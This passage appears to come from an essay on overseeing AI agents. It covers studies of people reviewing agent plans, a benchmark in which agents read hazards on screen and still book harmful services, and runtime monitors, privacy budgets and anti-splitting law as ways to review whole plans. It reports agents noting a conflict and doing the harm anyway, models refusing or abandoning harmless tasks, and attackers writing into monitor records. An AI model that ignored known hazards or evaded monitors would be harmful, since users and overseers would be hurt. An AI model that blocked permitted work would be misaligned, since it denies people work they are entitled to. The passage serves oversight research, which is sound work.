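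Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgement. All four groups were right about whether to trust a plan only about half the time. Editing also damaged plans that had been perfect. In a simple alarm-setting task, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when people left everything to it and 75% of the time when they could edit the plan.

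The two kinds of review caught different mistakes. In one task the assistant had to make two currency exchanges, but its plan combined them in one step, so it made only one. People who could correct each action but not the plan never fixed this, because the second exchange never came up as a separate step. People who could edit the plan got the right result 10% to 13% of the time. In another task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that ignored the request. Letting people check each action, without editing the plan, raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

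In principle, each kind of review can find errors that the other can't, but most people missed most of them. Across all six tasks, the average success rate was 54% with no review and 56% with both kinds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were also errors of competence, and people might be better at spotting a cruel plan than a badly formatted one, but the study doesn't test that.

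Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked at how to summarise what an agent has done. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent that showed its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

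The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

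The flowchart produced the worst results, although it gave the best overview of the process. An overview helps a reviewer see how the steps fit together, but it leaves out details such as an invented ticket price. In the charity's plan, each step is fine in detail, and the problem is visible only in the overview. A reviewer needs both the overview and the details to catch both kinds of mistake, but participants already complained that there was too much to read.

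In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links into the full record. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, though a row of green ticks could plausibly raise confidence in this way.

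Several people in the first study also wanted an option besides accepting or refusing a request, such as proposing an alternative. That would help with the problem raised earlier using Jackson and Pargetter's distinction, that a refusal may lead the agent to do something worse.

### Whether AI systems can supply the missing view

If people don't combine the steps, perhaps another AI system can. The test by Zhou and colleagues is relevant because its harms, such as booking a pregnant client into a hot tub at 40 °C, appear only when an agent combines information from several pages. Every task also has a harmless version, in this example a tub at 32 °C, and a version in which the user states the hazard in one sentence of the instruction. The researchers tested 11 models, some with two different settings.

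| Models | Did the harm when only the screens revealed it | Did the harm when the user stated it | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised computer-use models | 45.8–82.2% | 50.7–71.6% | 60.0–98.7% |
| General models (DeepSeek, Qwen) without extended reasoning | 70.9–91.6% | 7.4–22.0% | 93.1–99.6% |
| General models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi) with extended reasoning | 17.5–51.9% | 1.1–6.4% | 91.8–98.0% |
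| Proprietary models (Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol) | 0.0–3.6% | 0.0% | 24.2–83.6% |

The general models did the harm far less often when the user added one sentence pointing out the conflict. Qwen3.8-Max without extended reasoning did the harm in 91.6% of runs when it had to find the conflict itself, and in 10.9% when the user pointed it out. So the model had the relevant knowledge about safety but didn't apply it to what it had read. A general warning to look for dangers on the screen helped much less. With one DeepSeek model, it lowered the rate of harm from 77.6% to 55.5% without extended reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it.

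The agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact, and many had noticed the conflict. One agent booking an MRI scan wrote in its reasoning that the scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked it anyway. One DeepSeek model had written down the conflict in more than 80% of the runs in which it went on to do the harm.

The weakness seems to extend beyond ethics. When the researchers replaced some of the safety limits with budget limits, such as a maximum price for a tour, a DeepSeek model broke the limit in more than 90% of runs. Facts from earlier screens often failed to affect the final action, whatever their subject.

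In a test more useful for oversight, the researchers collected the relevant pages for each task and asked the same models only to judge whether the booking should proceed or stop. With extended reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless twins. The researchers also interrupted one DeepSeek model just before its final click and asked whether it should go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the client's record was on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the decisive fact in an email several screens earlier.

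Asking at the last click is similar to approving each step separately, and it fails for the same reason that a human reviewer misses the charity's plan. Putting the relevant pages side by side works far better, and it also works for people. When two human annotators judged a sample of 36 hazards, they never chose to go ahead with a harmful booking, and they approved the matching harmless one in 71 of 72 judgements.

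But the researchers knew which pages to collect. An agent's log might contain hundreds of pages, and the decisive fact might not be in the log at all. In some tasks the researchers put that fact in an email the agent didn't need to open. A DeepSeek model with extended reasoning opened the email in only 6% of runs, and caused the harm in 92.7%. In the nine runs where it opened the email, it caused the harm only once.

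The hazards were also ones that any careful assistant would act on, such as allergies and drug interactions. Nobody disputes that a pregnant woman should follow her doctor's advice to stay out of a very hot tub. Models may do worse on the charity's letter, where people could disagree about how soon after a death it is decent to ask for money.

The proprietary models almost never did the harm, but they left many of the harmless twin tasks unfinished. GPT-6.1-sol at its highest setting completed only 24.2% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it kept going until it ran out of steps, so its near-perfect safety record means little. At its lowest setting, it did the harm in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never did the harm, but it stopped without finishing in 20.9% of the harmless tasks.

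These false alarms matter more when real harms are rare. Suppose that 10 tasks in 1,000 hide a harm, and that a cautious model refers all 10 to a person, along with 20.9% of the other 990. The person then receives about 217 warnings, of which 207 are mistaken, or about twenty false alarms for every real one. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after fifty routine requests, so this person might also miss real harms among the false alarms.

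## Rules that let checks on steps cover the whole plan

People and AI systems both tend to miss how an agent's steps combine. Some rules avoid this problem by guaranteeing something about the whole series of steps, even if the checker only allows or blocks the next one. Researchers in computer security and data privacy have worked out when such guarantees are possible, and environmental law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s.

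### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied programs that check another program's actions one at a time and halt it if the next action would break a rule. Such a *monitor* can use a record of earlier actions, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. A reviewer who has a full record of an agent's steps and can refuse the next one is in much the same position.

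Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Each run of the program keeps or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can put that right.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*. An example is "Never disclose a patient's record to an outsider." A disclosure happens at a definite moment, no later action undoes it, and the monitor can halt the agent just before it happens.

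A safety property can also depend on several steps. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and blocks every message from then on. A similar rule would stop the charity's plan by forbidding the agent to send an appeal with a deadline to a mailing list it made from a search for recent deaths.

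For rules like these, stepwise checking is both sound and complete. It is sound, like checking a proof line by line, because the monitor never allows a first breach. It is also complete because a run that keeps the rule never contains a breach for later steps to repair.

Several monitors working side by side enforce all of their rules together, so it is safe to divide the work by rule. The patient whose two drugs went to two pharmacists died because the work was divided by step. If one pharmacist had checked the whole treatment for dangerous combinations and the other had checked it for wrong doses, the one checking combinations would have refused the second drug.

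Checks on individual steps can't enforce some moral requirements. Suppose an agent has borrowed money and must eventually repay it. However long it has waited, it could still repay tomorrow, so no step reveals a breach. Schneider discusses a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can stop acting altogether. In the care plan, a similar rule would let the agent cancel the patients' provider, and would then block every action except the enrolment. If the agent crashed before enrolling them, the patients would have no provider. To rule this out, a monitor would have to block the cancellation itself.

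A deadline doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent told to "repay by Friday" breaks the rule at a definite time, but halting it on Thursday doesn't prevent the breach if the debt is still unpaid. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes monitors that can do more than halt a program and can enforce some rules about what must eventually happen. For the care plan, a monitor might return patients to their old provider if the enrolment fails, as long as that provider will take them.

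Equal treatment is even harder to check, because no single run shows whether an agent treats applicants alike. In the loan experiment, the discrimination appeared only when the researchers compared applicants who were identical except for nationality. Schneider likewise points out that whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

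One can often replace such a requirement with a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as never showing the agent an applicant's nationality. But this rule also blocks harmless uses of nationality, such as helping an applicant find the right visa form. The agent may also still guess nationality from a name. Schneider notes that the most extreme of these stricter rules forbids everything.

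A vague requirement, such as keeping the charity's cancellation link easy to find, also has no definite point of breach until somebody chooses a limit for the monitor to enforce. So monitors solve the problem of accumulation once a person has set the limit, and the problem of interaction between steps once a person has foreseen the interaction. They don't help when a later step makes up for an earlier one.

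Researchers have begun to build monitors of this kind for AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole record against rules about order and history, and identifies any action that breaks them. Such checks depend on the record, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to write into it. The charity's rule would fail if the agent could remove the label from the mailing list. It would also fail if the agent took the names from newspaper obituaries, because the rule mentions only searches of the charity's records. Schneider also saw that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way of sending one.

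### A budget for privacy

Suppose a charity lets an analyst ask for statistics about its donors without seeing any records. The analyst asks how many donors were widowed this year, and then how many there were, not counting Mrs Green. Each total is harmless by itself, but the difference between them reveals whether Mrs Green lost her husband.

*Differential privacy* guards against this by adding random noise to each answer and limiting how much one person's record can affect it. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in a single person's record. A method M of answering questions has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

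Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S].

If ε is 0.1, changing Mrs Green's record from "married" to "widowed" can raise the chance of any result by at most about 10.5%, since e^0.1 is about 1.105.

The losses from successive questions add up. Suppose two questions have losses ε₁ and ε₂, and the analyst gets the answers a and b.

- Changing Mrs Green's record multiplies the chance of a by at most e^ε₁.
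- Once the analyst has a, changing the record multiplies the chance of b by at most e^ε₂.
- The chance of getting both answers is the product of these two chances, so changing the record multiplies it by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Twenty questions with a privacy loss of at most 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 2.0, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Smith (2025) adds in *Lecture 10* that no better general limit is possible under this definition. A looser definition that allows a tiny extra probability on top of the limit gives a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so asking a hundred times as many questions raises it about tenfold. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how fast privacy can degrade as the number of questions grows in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*.

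OpenDP's *Lecture 7 composition* describes a *privacy filter* that turns this arithmetic into a rule for approving requests. The filter starts with a budget, say 2.0, and subtracts the privacy loss from each question it answers. It refuses any question whose loss would exceed what is left. If twenty questions have used up the budget, it refuses the twenty-first, even if that question is identical to the first. A theorem guarantees that the whole exchange stays within the budget, so each approval is safe in that sense.

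The number 2.0 limits how much Mrs Green's record can affect what happens to her because of the answers. Suppose an insurer reads all twenty answers and would have a 5% chance of raising her premium if her record listed her as married. If it lists her as widowed, the chance can be at most 5% × e², or about 37%. After a single question at 0.1, the limit would be about 5.5%. A stricter budget protects her better but makes the answers less accurate. With a common method, a count at 0.1 is off by ten people on average, and a count at 2.0 by half a person.

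This works because the limit on the loss from each question holds whatever else the analyst asks. The words "whether or not" in Huemer's Two Rights principle require the same kind of independence, which a reviewer can't normally confirm. The filter therefore accounts for both accumulated losses and the interaction between the two questions about Mrs Green.

Adding up the privacy losses can still overstate the total. If an analyst requests the number of donors in each of twenty age bands separately, at 0.1 per band, the filter deducts 2.0 from the budget. But each donor belongs to only one band, so changing a donor's age alters at most two of the counts, and the privacy loss from the whole table is at most 0.2. A budget of 2.0 would therefore cover ten such tables if the analyst submitted each as a single request, but only one if the analyst requested each band separately.

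Most moral harms have no measure like ε. Exploiting someone's grief has no agreed unit, and the harm a letter does has no useful upper limit that holds in every context. If the charity had to count every letter as though it were going to someone newly widowed, it would use up its budget almost at once. Privacy budgets also record only losses, so a similar budget for patients' welfare would count the harm of the cancellation but not the benefit of the enrolment.

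The number also doesn't reflect why the analyst wants the answers. Cynthia Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that differential privacy deals with a problem that remains even after people have controlled who gets information and for what purposes. A charity could learn, with only a tiny loss of privacy for each donor, that recently widowed people give more when an appeal has a deadline, but how it then acts on that finding is a separate moral question. And if several charities hold data about Mrs Green, her privacy losses add up across all of them, but each charity's filter counts only the losses that charity causes.

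### Splitting a project to escape review

Environmental law deals with harms that have no single measure, so it instead requires reviewers to consider connected projects together. Many countries require an environmental assessment only when a project is large or likely to have significant effects, which gives developers a reason to submit one large project as several small ones.

The leading European case is *Commission v Ireland*, in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999). A European directive required projects likely to have significant effects to be assessed before they went ahead. Ireland exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares, land reclamation below 100 and new forests below 70. Adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years counted towards the forest limit, but several developers could still plant next to one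 another without an assessment if each stayed under 70 hectares.

No peat project in Ireland had ever had an assessment, although machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive. In the Burren, a limestone area in County Clare, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites averaging about 4 hectares each and covering 256 hectares in total. None had needed an assessment. Ireland replied that 256 hectares was little in an area of about 30,000, and that nobody had proved any developer was abusing the limits. The Court ruled against Ireland on forests, peat and land reclamation because its law did nothing to stop developers from defeating the directive's purpose by splitting projects. The Commission didn't have to prove actual abuse, since the fault was in the wording of the law.

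An agent may split its work into small requests because its software works that way, not to hide anything. On the Court's reasoning, an approval system that lets a harmful plan through in pieces is defective even if no agent has exploited it. The Court also objected that Ireland's limits were based only on size, because even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. A rule that exempts an agent's actions because they are cheap or short has the same weakness.

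The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for major actions that significantly affect the environment. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road in an Idaho forest so that companies could buy and remove timber. It assessed the road first and then two timber sales separately, and found no significant impact each time. A lower court thought that including the sales in the review of the road would involve "needless speculation", but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ordered a single statement covering the road and the sales.

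In a later ruling, *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc. v. US Forest Serv* (1993), the federal district court for western Washington explained that the aim is to stop agencies from dividing a project into actions that are insignificant individually but "collectively have a substantial impact". Zhou and colleagues' test for computer-using agents has almost the same structure, with harmless pages in place of insignificant actions.

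The American rule is now much weaker. *Thomas* relied on regulations about connected actions that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, had issued for the whole government. President Trump revoked the order behind those regulations in January 2025, and the Council withdrew them that April. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. The Act still applies, but the law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main framework. The environmental law group Earthjustice has objected to the Interior Department's new approach to splitting and connected actions.

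The other change came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The board's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but didn't fully analyse the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to. The Court held that the board didn't have to, because those were separate projects, even if foreseeable. It also told judges to defer to agencies about how far a review should extend. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* (2025), the majority left a narrow exception for projects closely connected in time and place. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* argues that the ruling and the loss of the regulations together weaken the review of cumulative effects.

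The Idaho road might still fall under the exception, because the same agency was planning both the road and the timber sales in the same stretch of forest. But the judges would now have to give considerable weight to the Forest Service's own view that the road was a separate project. The equivalent in AI oversight would be letting the agent or its developer decide which requests belong together. That would give them the control over the verdict that Huemer's Individuation Independence principle rules out.

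A rule against splitting can fix the problems of accumulation and interaction, and it also lets a reviewer approve steps as a package. But it works only if someone recognises that the steps are connected. That is easy for a road into a forest full of saleable timber, but harder for a search for widowed donors, which could have several purposes. The reviewer may also lack authority over the other steps. One of the Supreme Court's reasons was that the railway board had no authority over oil drilling, and the reviewer at one of 200 charities writing to the same widow has none over the other charities. The American Act also requires agencies only to study the effects, and an agency that finds serious damage may still go ahead. The rule therefore has the reviewer look at the whole project, but it doesn't settle whether the project is acceptable.

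### Approving a plan and asking again

A reviewer could approve the complete plan at the start and see further requests only if the agent departs from it. If the plan states how the agent will choose the recipients, the reviewer can refuse the charity's scheme before the first search. The reviewer can also approve the care plan as a whole. This approach reduces the number of requests, but the first review can easily fail, as it did when people in the plan-then-execute study trusted flawed plans.

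The definition of a departure from the plan determines when the agent must ask for new permission. If any unplanned action counts, the agent will ask often. Suppose a plan has forty steps, each with an independent 10% chance of needing a change. The agent will then ask four times on average, and only about 1.5% of such plans will finish without a new request. If only a change of goal counts, an agent with permission to raise money from donors in general could switch to targeting newly widowed people without asking.

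Portmore's standard for how specific a plan must be suggests a better definition, which counts any change in a morally relevant respect as a departure. The approved plan could list the people it affects, the information it uses and why, the money it spends, and any steps that can't be undone. Leaving out a step the plan depends on, such as the enrolment, should also count as a departure. But someone still has to decide in advance which respects are morally relevant.

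The agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has departed from the plan. "Do nothing outside the approved terms" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by halting the agent at the first action that doesn't fit. A missing enrolment is harder to catch unless the plan sets a deadline, because the enrolment, like the repayment of a loan, could still happen later. With a deadline, a monitor can detect the omission, but halting the agent won't enrol anyone.

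The agent also has to ask before it departs from the plan. At Clonfinane Bog, another site in the Irish case, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the 50-hectare limit. It had spread beyond 50 hectares by 1996, when someone first raised the question of an assessment. Agence Europe's *Ireland found guilty of failing to fully transcribe environmental impact assessments directive* (2008) reports a later ruling in which the Court rejected assessments carried out after work had begun. A late review is even less useful when an agent has already sent the letters.

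Some plans are too vague at first for one approval to cover everything. British planners could give a building project outline permission and approve the details later. Estates Gazette describes how the European Commission took the UK to court over this system, after a council received advice that national law allowed an environmental assessment only at the outline stage. An agent's plan to "contact suitable donors" is also an outline, because it doesn't specify what makes a donor suitable, which is the morally important detail. The reviewer should approve it only on condition that the agent comes back with a list of donors and its reasons for choosing them.

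Frequent revisions can turn this method back into stepwise approval. Suppose the charity's agent has permission to look up widowed donors and write to them about correcting how their envelopes are addressed. After the search, it asks to replace the letter with an appeal for a gift by Friday. A reviewer who sees only the old and new wording may well approve, since the charity sends such appeals all the time. To notice that the appeal would go to donors selected because they were widowed, the reviewer needs to see the whole revised plan, including the steps the agent has already taken.

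Small revisions can also accumulate. An agent with permission to write to 500 donors could ask ten times to add 5% more, and end up writing to 814. Each request looks minor compared with the last approved version, but the total is 63% above the original. The reviewer should see each revision alongside the first approved plan, and a large enough total change should require a new approval of the whole plan.

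If an agent has to revise its plan after almost every step, even this amounts to stepwise approval with a better record, and the reviewer's attention is likely to fade as the requests increase. For exploratory work, it may be better to approve limits on which records the agent may read, whom it may contact and how much it may spend, rather than a sequence of steps. A monitor can enforce these limits however often the plan changes. But they would still allow the appeal to widowed donors unless one of them restricted how the agent may use the knowledge that someone has died.
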